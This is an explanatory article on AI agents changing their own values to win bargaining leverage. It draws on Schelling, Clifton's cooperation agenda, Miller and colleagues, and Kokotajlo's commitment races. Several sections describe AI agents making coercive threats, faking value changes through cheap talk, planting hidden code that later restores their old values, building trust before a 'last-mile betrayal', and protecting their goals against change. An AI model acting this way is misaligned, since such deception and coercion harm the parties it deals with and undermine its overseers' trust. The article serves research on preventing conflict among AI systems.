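# AI agents changing their own values to gain bargaining leverage

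## Threats, commitments and the 2019 research agenda

An AI agent that can change its own goals might do so to get better terms from others, since an agent that would rather fight than accept a small share is hard to refuse. If several agents do this at once, they may end up in a conflict that none of them originally wanted.

Value self-modification is an agent's deliberate change to its own goals or preferences, or its choice of different goals for a successor, meaning an agent that it builds or appoints to act in its place. Bargaining here means any attempt to settle a dispute over something that several parties want, whether that is the price of a house or a stretch of territory. Much of the underlying theory goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied threats during the first nuclear arms race. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*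 (2020) set out how researchers might apply and extend that theory for powerful AI systems.

### A threat that a rational target ignores

Game theorists describe what each player wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the player prefers. A player can value money or land, but also revenge or the welfare of strangers. A player is rational in this sense if it chooses the option with the highest expected utility. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by switching while the others keep theirs.

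In a game between two players who meet once, Threatener first decides whether to threaten to damage something Target cares about unless Target hands over some resources. Target then gives in or refuses. If Target refuses, Threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. In Clifton's figures for a simplified version, Target loses 5 and Threatener gains 5 if Target gives in, while Target loses 10 and Threatener loses 2 if the threat is carried out. We also assume that both get 0 if Threatener drops the threat.

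Working backward from the end solves the game. Once Target has refused, Threatener loses 2 by carrying out the threat and nothing by dropping it. The damage can no longer change Target's decision, so Threatener drops the threat. Target can work this out in advance, so it refuses.

Nash equilibrium alone does not give this answer. Suppose Threatener plans to threaten and to punish any refusal, and Target plans to give in. Target loses 5 but would lose 10 by refusing, and Threatener cannot gain more than 5, so neither has a reason to switch. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium even though Threatener would never choose to carry out the punishment if Target refused. In 1965, Reinhard Selten ruled out such cases with a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points that the players never get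 to. Schelling's work on credible commitments inspired the test, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper for that year's economics prize. The threat in the one-shot game is not credible, because Target has no good reason to believe that Threatener will carry it out.

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Subgame perfection predicts that the first player will offer very little and the second will accept, but people typically reject unfair splits. Clifton treats this as equivalent to carrying out the threat in the one-shot game. Repetition can also make a threat credible, because a player who expects further encounters may accept the loss of 2 now to be believed later. The most general way to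 make a threat credible requires neither human anger nor repeated play.

### Giving up the option to back down

The outcome of the threat game changes if Threatener destroys its own ability to drop the threat before making it, and Target sees this happen. Target must then choose between losing 5 and losing 10, so it gives in. Threatener does better by removing one of its own options, because it gains 5 and never has to carry out the threat, which would lose it 2.

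In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) built a theory of bargaining around the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A commitment binds an agent to a later action, or leaves it worse off if it does not take that action.

In Schelling's main illustration, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows the true figure, so the buyer can't convince the seller just by claiming that $16,000 is the limit. Schelling's advice is to "make it true". The buyer makes an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost $22,000, more than the house is worth, so the buyer really would refuse. A seller who has seen the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house.

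Schelling considers another way a buyer could make it true that a house is worth only $16,000 to them. A buyer who wants the house because it is close to work could move the business elsewhere. The price would fall, but so would the house's value to the buyer, so the buyer gains nothing. Which preference an agent changes therefore matters a lot. The buyer gains by making a bad deal unattractive while still wanting the house.

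The bet is also weak because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and the negotiation then continues with the third party. If the buyer's own preferences had genuinely changed, the seller would have no one to pay for a release.

Two of Schelling's other devices come close to value self-modification. One is to hand the negotiation to an agent with different incentives. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than the driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. The other is revenge. A threatener might pretend to want revenge so badly that it no longer cares about the damage to itself, but Schelling thought this was probably easiest for "the truly revengeful". This limits human negotiators, who cannot simply decide to become vengeful, but an agent with access to its own goals might be able to.

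A commitment works only if the other side learns of it in time and believes it will hold. Schelling imagines two parties bargaining by letter, where signing an offer makes it final but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives, there is no sale, even though a range of prices would have suited both. The danger is milder in practice because people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. Schelling noted that most of their methods are ambiguous, unsure or only occasionally available.

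### Chicken

The game that best captures two-sided commitment is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or drive on. These are Clifton's payoffs, with the first driver's number first:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First driver drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between going straight and swerving. If the other driver goes straight with probability *p*, swerving yields −*p* on average and going straight yields 1 − 11*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one tenth. Each driver then goes straight 10% of the time, they crash 1% of the time, and each averages −0.1, which is worse than if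 both had swerved.

A driver can win a game of Chicken by committing not to swerve. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10, so they swerve. But both drivers can think of this, and if they throw out their wheels at the same time, they crash and each gets −10. Clifton worries that AI systems could fall into this kind of race to commit first.

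The risk of a crash also depends on how much a driver loses by yielding. If a driver who swerved alone lost 5 instead of 1, by the same calculation each driver would go straight one time in six, and the chance of a crash would nearly triple, to about 2.8%. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reaches a similar conclusion with its own version of the game, in which two countries decide whether to mobilize over a disputed territory. It finds that, for plausible values, improving the loser's payoff makes war less likely.

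### Clifton's agenda

The Effective Altruism Foundation posted the agenda in parts on the forum LessWrong in December 2019, and the complete document is dated January 2020. In March 2020 the foundation kept its name only for its legal entities, and its research arm, the Foundational Research Institute, became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced the change together with the hiring of Clifton as research director. The agenda is therefore linked to both the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk, but the two names refer to the same group, which works on reducing risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

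Clifton aims to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among "transformative" AI systems, meaning AI that causes change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such failures include destructive conflict, coercion, and situations where each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off for a long time. They do not require AI systems with bad goals, or even independent AI agents, since people using powerful but narrow tools could also cause them. After a section on strategy and governance, the agenda covers credibility, peaceful ways of bargaining, present-day machine learning, human overseers and the foundations of rational choice.

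The 2019 research agenda devotes a section to credibility because of a puzzle about why rational parties go to war. War is destructive, so there ought to be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon defended three explanations of why they might fight anyway. They may be unable to commit to the terms of a settlement, they may have private information about their chances in a war and an incentive to misrepresent it, or the object of the dispute may be impossible to divide.

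Clifton gives little weight to indivisibility, following an argument by Robert Powell. Suppose two countries each value a territory at 100. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and the war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Fighting is then worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second. Drawing lots for the whole territory at the same odds is worth 60 and 40, so both do better than by fighting, without dividing the territory.

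The lottery works only if the loser of the draw hands over the territory when it could still fight for it, which is the commitment problem again, and if the countries agree on the odds. If each privately believes that it would win 80% of the time, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 gives 60 to both. Talking may not help, because each gains by looking stronger than it is. Clifton cites a model by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay in which countries do not know each other's strength. In that model, a settlement that always avoids war exists only if war is costly enough, because the terms must satisfy each country even when it is as strong as it could be.

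In this account, commitment helps agents avoid war, but in Chicken and the threat game they use it to coerce each other. The ability that lets an agent commit to honouring a settlement may also let it commit to causing massive destruction if its demands are not met. Clifton acknowledges that a better understanding of credible commitment might make coercive threats more common and more effective.

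### What Clifton wrote about self-modification

The agenda has few passages on self-modification, and most are short. In the introduction, Clifton lists three machine abilities that could change how powerful actors deal with one another: making credible commitments, modifying themselves or creating successors, and modelling other agents. He connects the first two in the outline, writing that changes in machines' ability to modify themselves and to verify one another's internal workings "are likely to change the nature of credible commitments".

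Section 3.1, on commitment capabilities, adds in one clause that advanced AI systems may be fairly transparent to one another and "capable of self-modifying or constructing sophisticated commitment devices". Clifton does not specify there what an agent would change about itself, or whether it would change its values. The questions that follow are partly sceptical, since AI systems lack the evolved signs of anger that help make human threats believable. Clifton also asks whether a system that is becoming harder for its overseers to understand might make commitments early, while the overseers still understand it well enough to believe those commitments.

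Only section 4.2 of the agenda works out a change of goals in any detail, and its purpose is defensive. An agent adds a surrogate goal, which has no worth to its original values, so that threats will target that goal instead. Clifton also makes a broader proposal, to model an agent that chooses which utility function to commit to before any threat arrives, partly by considering what threats each one would provoke. An agent could use the same calculation to find the utility function that wins it the largest concessions, though Clifton does not propose this. Either use would be harder because, as Clifton notes, advanced AI systems are unlikely to have goals that others can easily identify, so they would have to signal a change through their behaviour.

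The footnotes to that section cite earlier work on the idea. In 1990, Werner Raub described "preference adaptation", in which players change their preferences to reach better outcomes for everyone, and applied it to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems will try to preserve their utility functions. If Omohundro is right, an agent would need a strong reason to change its own, such as a bargain good enough to outweigh the loss.

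Section 7.1 is indirectly relevant. Clifton writes there that rational agents may sometimes want to bind themselves to a policy so that others cannot exploit them, but may hesitate if they suspect that the model of the world behind the policy is wrong.

Clifton does not write in the agenda that an agent could adopt aggressive values and then be unable to give them up. A reader can reach that worry only by combining the warning about agents that hurry to commit to threats, the clause in section 3.1, and the agent that picks a utility function with threats in mind. A later document, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, comes closer to stating it. It explicitly counts changes to an agent's values or preferences as commitments, and it warns of lock-in, where even the agent that adopted a commitment or a set of values can no longer revise it. Its example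 involves a fixed demand rather than a desire to fight, with two AI systems each locking a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource.

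## How a change of values can win a better deal

An agent normally has good reason to keep its goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until someone reprograms it to burn them. It then works against everything it used to want. For this reason, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) predicts that AI systems will protect their utility functions. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) similarly argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.

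Omohundro allows three exceptions but considers two of them obscure or unlikely. The remaining one, which Omohundro credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, arises in conflicts. An agent changes its utility function so that it values retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then reveals the new function to its opponent. An opponent that believes the change is real may decide not to attack. Bostrom describes a friendlier use of the same ability. An agent makes keeping its commitments a final goal and lets potential partners verify this, so that they will trust it with deals.

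### Why acting tough is not enough

An obvious objection is that the agent could keep its old values and behave as if it had the new ones. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, put this as a riddle about an AGI, an AI with general rather than narrow abilities. Suppose π is the best behaviour according to the agent's current utility function U, and π′ is the best behaviour according to some altered function U′. The change is an improvement according to U only if π′ does better than π according to U. But π was already the best, and if π′ is better, the agent could switch to π′ without changing U.

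They answer that π′ can include changing U, because other agents respond to the values they observe in an agent as well as to its behaviour. In their extreme case, a villain with a brain scanner will destroy everything the victim cares about unless the victim's utility function changes. Acting differently does not help, because the villain reads the utility function directly.

An opponent in a negotiation needs only a good prediction of how the agent will respond to a final offer, which it can make without a scanner. An agent that really prefers no deal to a small share will refuse one, but an agent that is only acting tough will accept in the end because it still prefers a small share to nothing. The opponent can work out that the second agent will accept, just as Target did in the threat game.

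### Splitting $100

Miller and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. One agent's utility function gives it enormous disutility if it receives less than 80% of the money. Miller and colleagues expect the other agent to give it at least $80, but if both agents had this utility function, neither would get anything.

Read literally, this utility function would not work. An agent that gets nothing has also received less than 80%, so it would be as unhappy with no deal as with $50 and have no reason to refuse the $50. The agent has to rank every share under $80 *below* no deal, much as Schelling's bet made an expensive house worse than no house.

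Suppose the agent adopts that ranking, and the opponent knows it and cares only about money. The opponent gets nothing if it offers less than $80 and $20 if it offers $80, so it offers $80. If the two would otherwise have split the money evenly, the change earned the agent an extra $30 by the standard of its old values, and the agent never had to act on its new ones.

The opponent may doubt that the change is real. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to the change being real, and suppose that an unchanged agent would settle for $50. If the opponent insists on half, it gets $50 when the change is fake and nothing when it is real, an average of 50(1 − *q*) dollars. If it concedes, it gets $20 for certain. It therefore concedes only if 50(1 − *q*) is less than 20, that is, if *q* is above 0.6.

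The agent takes a risk too. If it really has changed and the opponent insists on half anyway, there is no deal and the agent loses the $50 it could have had. At a demand of $80, the change pays only if the agent expects the opponent to concede more than 62.5% of the time, since 62.5% of 80 is 50. The same two calculations for other demands give:

| Agent's demand | Opponent concedes if its belief in the change is above | Change pays if the chance of a concession is above |
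|---|---|---|
| $60 | 20% | 83% |
| $80 | 60% | 62.5% |
| $95 | 90% | 53% |

If an agent changes its values to back a modest demand, the demand can succeed even when the opponent has little confidence that the change is real. But the agent gains little, so it has to be fairly sure that the change will work. An extreme demand could win enough to justify a gamble, but it works only if the opponent is almost certain that the agent's values have changed. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, studied a population in which more successful attitudes to bargaining spread and opponents can see how tough someone is. For one important class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough.

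### When a change pays

Miller and colleagues name three conditions that probably cover most cases of an agent changing its utility function. The agent must expect the change to leave it better off as measured by its old utility function, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. They consider the expected gain decisive, and think an agent will rarely expect one unless the other two conditions hold.

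To estimate the expected gain from changing its values, an agent has to subtract what it will lose in other negotiations because of the change. Suppose it later meets a partner who can get $30 elsewhere. That partner will not accept $20, so the negotiation fails. With its old values, the agent could have agreed to a split that left it with as much as $70. A change tailored to one opponent is therefore a poor choice for an agent that cannot predict whom it will meet next.

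Even so, situations in which some change would pay may be very common. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that in almost every game of a broad class, a player gains from some distortion of its preferences if opponents can see it. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the player's real payoff, where *x* is its own action and *y* the opponent's, and let *t* measure how far its preferences depart from that payoff. A small increase in *t* changes the payoff at the rate

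(∂π/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*t*) + (∂π/∂*y*)(d*y*/d*t*).

At *t* = 0 the player is already choosing its best action, so ∂π/∂*x* is zero, the first term vanishes, and a slight distortion has almost no direct effect on its payoff. The second term, the effect of the opponent's response, is almost never exactly zero. If it is negative, a slight distortion in the opposite direction helps. The proof covers games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as prices or quantities. In some games, a little altruism does better than toughness.

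An agent's power affects how much it cares about how others treat it. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that quickly becomes the most powerful agent to keep its goals, because nobody else's reaction matters to it. An AI that faces a few strong rivals would probably change its goals somewhat.

They also consider extreme competition, in which many AGIs with the same technology compete for resources, do not coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind. In their example, each AGI meets a random partner every day in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the two can reliably cooperate only by showing that their values will lead them to cooperate. If devoting more of its utility function to influencing others gains an AGI more resources, competition pushes the fraction it devotes toward 100%. The survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function and almost nothing left of their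 original goals.

Miller and colleagues stress that this convergence is only a possibility. The AGIs might agree to limit the competition, or the best values might depend on which values the other AGIs have adopted. If aggressive agents do well against passive ones but badly against each other, some of both will survive. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that more influence always brings more resources. In their daily game, the winning values are those of a reliable partner, so the example gives little reason to expect that competition would favour toughness.

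### Precedents in economics

Economists had asked long before what preferences a person would choose to have. Frank (1987) points out in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that someone who blushes when lying is embarrassed at the time, but being known to blush helps them wherever others need to trust them. In Frank's model, tastes develop because they commit people to actions that will later look unattractive.

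Unlike Frank's blushers, who do not choose to blush, the players in Raub's *A General Game-Theoretic Model of Preference Adaptations in Problematic Social Situations* (1990) choose their preferences. If they all choose to prefer cooperation as long as the others cooperate, none can gain more than a negligible amount by choosing differently. But they change their preferences in order to cooperate, not to win a larger share.

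Work on strategic delegation is closer to tough bargaining. A company's owner might appoint a manager whose only task is to keep the firm in its market, whatever happens to profits. That manager will fight a new competitor harder than the owner would, and a competitor who knows this may stay away. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a common theme in this literature is that people often want a delegate who is less desperate for agreement than they are. Human delegates have preferences of their own, but people could in theory choose an AI delegate's preferences quite freely. Hadfield and Koh suggest modelling this as a "preference selection game", in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain.

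### Devices, decision procedures and successors

A principal can keep its own goals by appointing a delegate or building a successor with different ones. This is safer for the principal, but the opponent also has to check whether the principal can recall or overrule the delegate, since it may do so if the talks go badly. An agent that changes its own values avoids this problem because no principal remains who still wants the old outcome.

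External devices, such as Schelling's bet, change an agent's options or their consequences but not its wishes. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model an AI system that acts for a user and cannot betray the other side, and they note that it needs no preferences of its own. Outsiders can understand a simple device, but *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 post by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that simple devices handle unforeseen events badly and that a clever agent may have arranged a way out beforehand. Unlike an agent bound by a device, an agent with new values does not want to escape its commitment, and it can apply those values to situations that no device could anticipate.

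An agent could also keep its utility function and change how it makes decisions. For example, it might adopt a rule of carrying out every threat it has made, even when this lowers its utility. In the $100 game, it would then refuse $50 while still preferring $50 to nothing, and the opponent would see the same refusal as from an agent that had changed its values. But the rule applies only to threats the agent has made, while new values affect everything it does.

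### What the opponent can see

An AI system could let others inspect its code. Miller and colleagues also suggest that a group of AGIs could submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. Without such arrangements, others can still infer some of what an agent wants from its choices, and the agent can hide this only by acting against its own interests.

None of these methods is perfect, and *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in observation can eliminate the advantage of committing first. The same logic applies to the $100 game if changing values has a small cost. An opponent that is certain the agent will change dismisses any contrary evidence as an error and concedes anyway, so the agent can save the cost by not changing. An opponent that is certain the agent won't change dismisses evidence of a change in the same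 way, so the agent gains nothing by changing.

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that Bagwell's result holds only if each player does one thing for certain. If the agent only sometimes changes its values, the opponent has a reason to take the evidence seriously. Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium with this kind of randomness, and when the noise is small, the outcome is close to that of perfect observation. A laboratory test, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, compared four versions of a similar game with signals of different quality and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

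A little noise in what an opponent sees therefore probably doesn't prevent a better deal, but an opponent who sees almost nothing is a serious obstacle. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003), evolution eliminates all toughness from the Ultimatum Game unless the proposer directly observes the other player's commitment to reject low offers. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* considers players who commit to treating several different outcomes as equally good. The commitment can change the result of a game if opponents notice it often enough, but not if they hardly ever do.

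Experiments suggest that people can get a better deal by binding themselves, though they tend to demand less than they could. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of participants play the Ultimatum Game for 12 euros. In one version, the responder could first commit to rejecting anything below a chosen amount. Software enforced the commitment, so nobody's values had to change. Since the proposer got 2 euros if the talks failed, a purely self-interested responder should have demanded 10. Responders mostly demanded about half, which Chlaß and Miettinen attribute partly to a concern for equal opportunity. They also describe a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy, in which sending a delegate with visible incentives benefited whichever side did so.

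### Faked changes, hidden reversion and reputation

The agent would often do better to fake the change. In the $100 game, a convincing fake earns $80, just as a real change does. If the opponent insists on half, the faker can still take $50, while the changed agent gets nothing. Game theorists call a mere claim to be tough "cheap talk", and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists it among the deceptive bargaining strategies open to AI agents. Miller and colleagues expect opponents to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and they expect AGIs to favour utility functions that others can easily verify.

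A real change may also be temporary. An agent could hide a program near its code that later restores its old values. Once changed, the agent would not want those values back, so Miller and colleagues expect it to spend resources searching for anything its past self may have planted. Others would trust it less in the meantime. The risk of reversal matters most for alliances and long-term promises, because in a single negotiation the new values have to last only until the parties reach a deal.

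The target of a threat may also refuse to verify what the threatening agent wants. Verification can take a lot of resources and may require both sides to cooperate. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that a potential partner has a reason to take part, while a potential victim does not. Agents might therefore find it much easier to prove that they will keep a promise than that they will carry out a threat.

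Openness can also hurt the agent. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the AGI can lie, the attacker can't trust what it says about the castle and, being uncertain, only raids the surrounding fields. If everyone knows that the AGI can't lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak and destroy it. The AGI may prefer a certain raid to an even chance of losing the castle.

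An agent that expects many negotiations can build a reputation for firmness and may not need new values. But the ability to change values makes reputation less reliable. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent could break a promise and then win back trust by visibly making itself honest, so it loses less by breaking the promise, and others have less reason to rely on its record. An agent that could make itself honest but chooses not to also looks suspicious. Even without value changes, a good record in small matters is weak evidence of how an agent will act in large ones, because it can build up trust and then betray it when the stakes are highest, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls "last-mile betrayal".

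An opponent might respond by adopting values that make giving in to blackmail extremely unpleasant. Blackmailers who knew this would probably leave it alone, but the opponent would first have to define blackmail. Miller and colleagues think that insisting on $80 of the $100 comes close to blackmail, but they cannot easily distinguish it from insisting on $50, or from a barista refusing to hand over a latte without payment. The opponent would turn down ordinary trades if its definition were too broad, and would still give in to some threats if it were too narrow.

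### Present-day models

Much of this theory assumes an agent with a definite utility function that it can edit and show to others. It is unclear how well this describes large language models, the systems behind most current AI agents. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which these models behaved as if they were maximizing expected utility, but also work that questions whether the models' preferences are stable or steerable. Their review dates from September 2025, so it covers models that developers have since replaced.

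Developers can change how a model behaves by training it further, but the training may also change its behavior in other areas. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that, after researchers trained it to write insecure code, also began to suggest that a user having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin. An agent that tried to make itself tougher in one negotiation could face the same problem. Verifying the change is harder still, because even developers cannot be sure what their models are optimizing for.

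Agents can at least identify themselves to each other. Ao and Wu describe the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard that requires an agent to publish a card with details such as its provider, version and capabilities. The card does not certify any limits on the agent's behaviour. An opponent that reads the card may learn which model it is dealing with, but not whether someone has retrained that model or told it to hold out for 80%.

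No published experiment appears to test whether an AI agent can get a better deal by changing its own values. The closest is probably *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which is about giving language-model agents surrogate goals of the kind Clifton described. In that paper, people choose the agent's new goal, and their aim is to limit the damage from threats rather than to win a larger share.

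## Commitment races and the lock-in of hawkish values

In the $100 game, changing its values gained an agent $30 because its opponent's values stayed the same. If both agents can change their values, each has the same reason to do so, and they may end up worse off than if neither could. The hawk–dove game, which biologists use to study contests between animals, shows how this can happen.

### Hawks and doves

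Two agents compete for a prize worth 100. A hawk fights for the prize, while a dove shares it with another dove and gives way to a hawk. Two doves therefore get 50 each, and a hawk that meets a dove takes all 100. When two hawks meet, the winner gets 100 and the loser suffers damage of 200. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects (100 − 200)/2 = −50.

As in Chicken, an agent does best to play dove against a hawk and hawk against a dove. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If a fraction *p* of agents are hawks, a hawk averages 100 − 150*p* and a dove averages 50 − 50*p*, which are equal when *p* is one half. A quarter of meetings then end in fights, and each agent averages 25, half of what it would get if everyone were a dove.

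Suppose one agent adopts hawkish values, so that it prefers fighting to giving way even though fighting has a lower payoff. An opponent that sees the change will get −50 if it fights and 0 if it gives way, so it gives way. The agent gets 100 instead of 25 without fighting.

The trouble starts when both agents can change their values and neither immediately sees whether the other has. Let *r* be the chance that the opponent has changed. An agent that also changes gets −50 if the opponent has changed and 100 if not, averaging 100 − 150*r*. An agent that waits gives way to a changed opponent and gets 0, but gets 25 from the ordinary game if the opponent hasn't changed, averaging 25 − 25*r*. Changing is the better choice whenever *r* is below 0.6. In equilibrium, each agent changes 60% of the time, 40% of meetings end in fights, and each agent averages only 10. Both would be better off if neither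 could change. But an agent that gave up the ability alone would get nothing, because its opponent would then be sure to change.

### The race to commit

Clifton worried about AI systems racing to commit in games like Chicken. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) makes the general argument about agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about, including whether someone created it by making a threat. Kokotajlo calls such agents consequentialists, using the word more narrowly than usual.

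In Kokotajlo's terms, such an agent is both a bully and a coward. It threatens others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating, and it gives in to credible threats unless it has a reputation worth protecting. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

An agent adapts to any commitment it knows about when it chooses, even one it only inferred by reasoning about the other agent, so committing "first" does not depend on clock time. Knowing more can therefore be a disadvantage, and each agent has a reason to commit before it has learned or thought much. The agents would do better as a group if they all waited, but each gains by committing early. Early commitments are likely to be poorly thought out, and they may conflict if the agents make them without knowing about each other's.

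Kokotajlo gives an example in which neither side sets out to exploit anyone. Two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist bullying and punish it heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they get stuck in all-out war.

Both solutions are standard definitions of a reasonable split. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, are dividing 100 units of computing power, and Bob has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution is an even split, which gives the largest product (50 × 50 = 2,500) but gives Bob everything Bob could want and Alice only half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice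 about 67 units and Bob about 33, which is two thirds of the maximum for each. If Alice has adopted the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and Bob the Nash standard, Alice will ask for 67 and Bob for 50, and each will see the other as a bully.

Kokotajlo claims that the stakes are high enough to justify much more thought about preventing such wars, though he does not say they are the likely outcome.

### Two demands for 60%

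The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs whose successors each demand 60% of a resource. The successors end up in conflict because each AI locks in its successor's demand some time before the other AI can verify it. Both may therefore lock in 60% before seeing that the other has done the same, and the demands add up to 120%.

The center doubts that it would always help for each AI to demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. Suppose Alice's successor will settle for 40% if it finds that Bob's has locked in 60%. If Bob knows this, he can lock in 60% unconditionally and be sure to get it. Alice can foresee this, so she may keep her demand unconditional too. Anyone who learns that an agent will back down can treat it as a dove, so the choice between a firm demand and a revocable one is another hawk–dove game.

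### Why hawkish values persist

An agent that has changed its values judges every further change by the new ones.

Omohundro's argument that agents will protect their goals also applies to hawkish goals adopted for bargaining leverage. Suppose the agent that came to rank every share under $80 below no deal no longer faces its original opponent, and its new partners will offer at most $50. Changing back and accepting would serve its original goal, but the agent refuses because its present goal ranks those deals as worse than nothing.

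Miller and colleagues describe how an agent could completely lose its original goal through a series of voluntary changes. An AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks form an alliance, and to build trust, each changes its values to care equally about both. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their mixed values, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the first AI now wants to get rid of the paperclips it was built to make.

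The paperclip maximizer could have protected itself by adding a clause when it first changed its values, so that it would never want to change them again unless doing so also served its original goal. But the clause can make it a less attractive ally. Miller and colleagues point out that others will trust an agent less if its past values make its current ones easier to change. A thumbtack maximizer has little reason to rely on a partner that might stop valuing thumbtacks the next time it modifies itself.

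The problem is worse for a hawkish agent. The clause in Miller and colleagues' example only blocks further harmful changes, so it would not free an agent from hawkish values that no longer helped it. To do that, a clause would have to restore the old values whenever that would serve the old goal. But $20 serves the old goal better than nothing, so an opponent who knew about the clause could hold out until it took effect. If the agent instead arranged to change back only after a deal, its threat would remain credible, but it would keep its hawkish values if the talks failed, which is when it would most need to change back.

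### Would capable agents avoid the race?

One objection is that a capable agent would foresee the danger and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that agents will weigh the value of further thought, but the advantage of going early will still push them to commit sooner than they should. He adds that they may commit early in their development, before they are wise enough to choose well. The hawk–dove calculation supports the first part of this reply, because both agents in it understand the risk perfectly and each still changes its values 60% of the time.

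People also make fewer threats and fight fewer damaging battles than this theory might suggest. Kokotajlo answers that people cannot make lifelong commitments by editing their own code, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against. An AI may also care less about its reputation if it does not expect to live among other powerful agents. And people do make brutal threats, especially where no authority keeps order. The first answer assumes that AIs will be able to edit their goals precisely, which is uncertain for systems like today's. The comparison with people is still fairly reassuring where AI agents operate under enforceable laws.

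### Updatelessness

The most ambitious objection is that a better way of making decisions would remove the race altogether. An updateless agent uses its initial beliefs to choose the plan that looks best, and the plan covers how it will respond to anything it might learn. It then follows that plan even when new information makes part of it look bad.

In the threat game, an ordinary Target gives in to a credible threat. An updateless Target may have decided in advance to refuse all threats, because threateners who can predict this have no reason to threaten it. It needs neither hawkish values nor an outside device to make its refusal credible.

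The agent can also refuse only some of the time. Suppose it considers 50 out of 100 fair and the other side demands 60. If the agent accepts with a probability just below five sixths, the other side gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it gains nothing by asking for more. A comment on an April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, applies similar reasoning to agents that make themselves incapable of compromise. Refusing such an agent punishes its earlier decision to make itself that way, even if it can no longer change its mind.

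This works only if whoever made that decision expected the refusal. Agents may also disagree about what is fair. If each thinks it deserves 55, it will accept the other's demand for 55 a little less than 45/55 of the time, so nearly one deal in five fails, which is still much better than certain war.

Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so it can itself be part of the race. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) doubts that updatelessness would lead agents to coordinate. In a comment on that post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a rational agent should never need to avoid information. An updateless agent reacts to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, so learning does not harm it. The only exception Yudkowsky allows is an opponent that harms itself to punish the agent for learning something.

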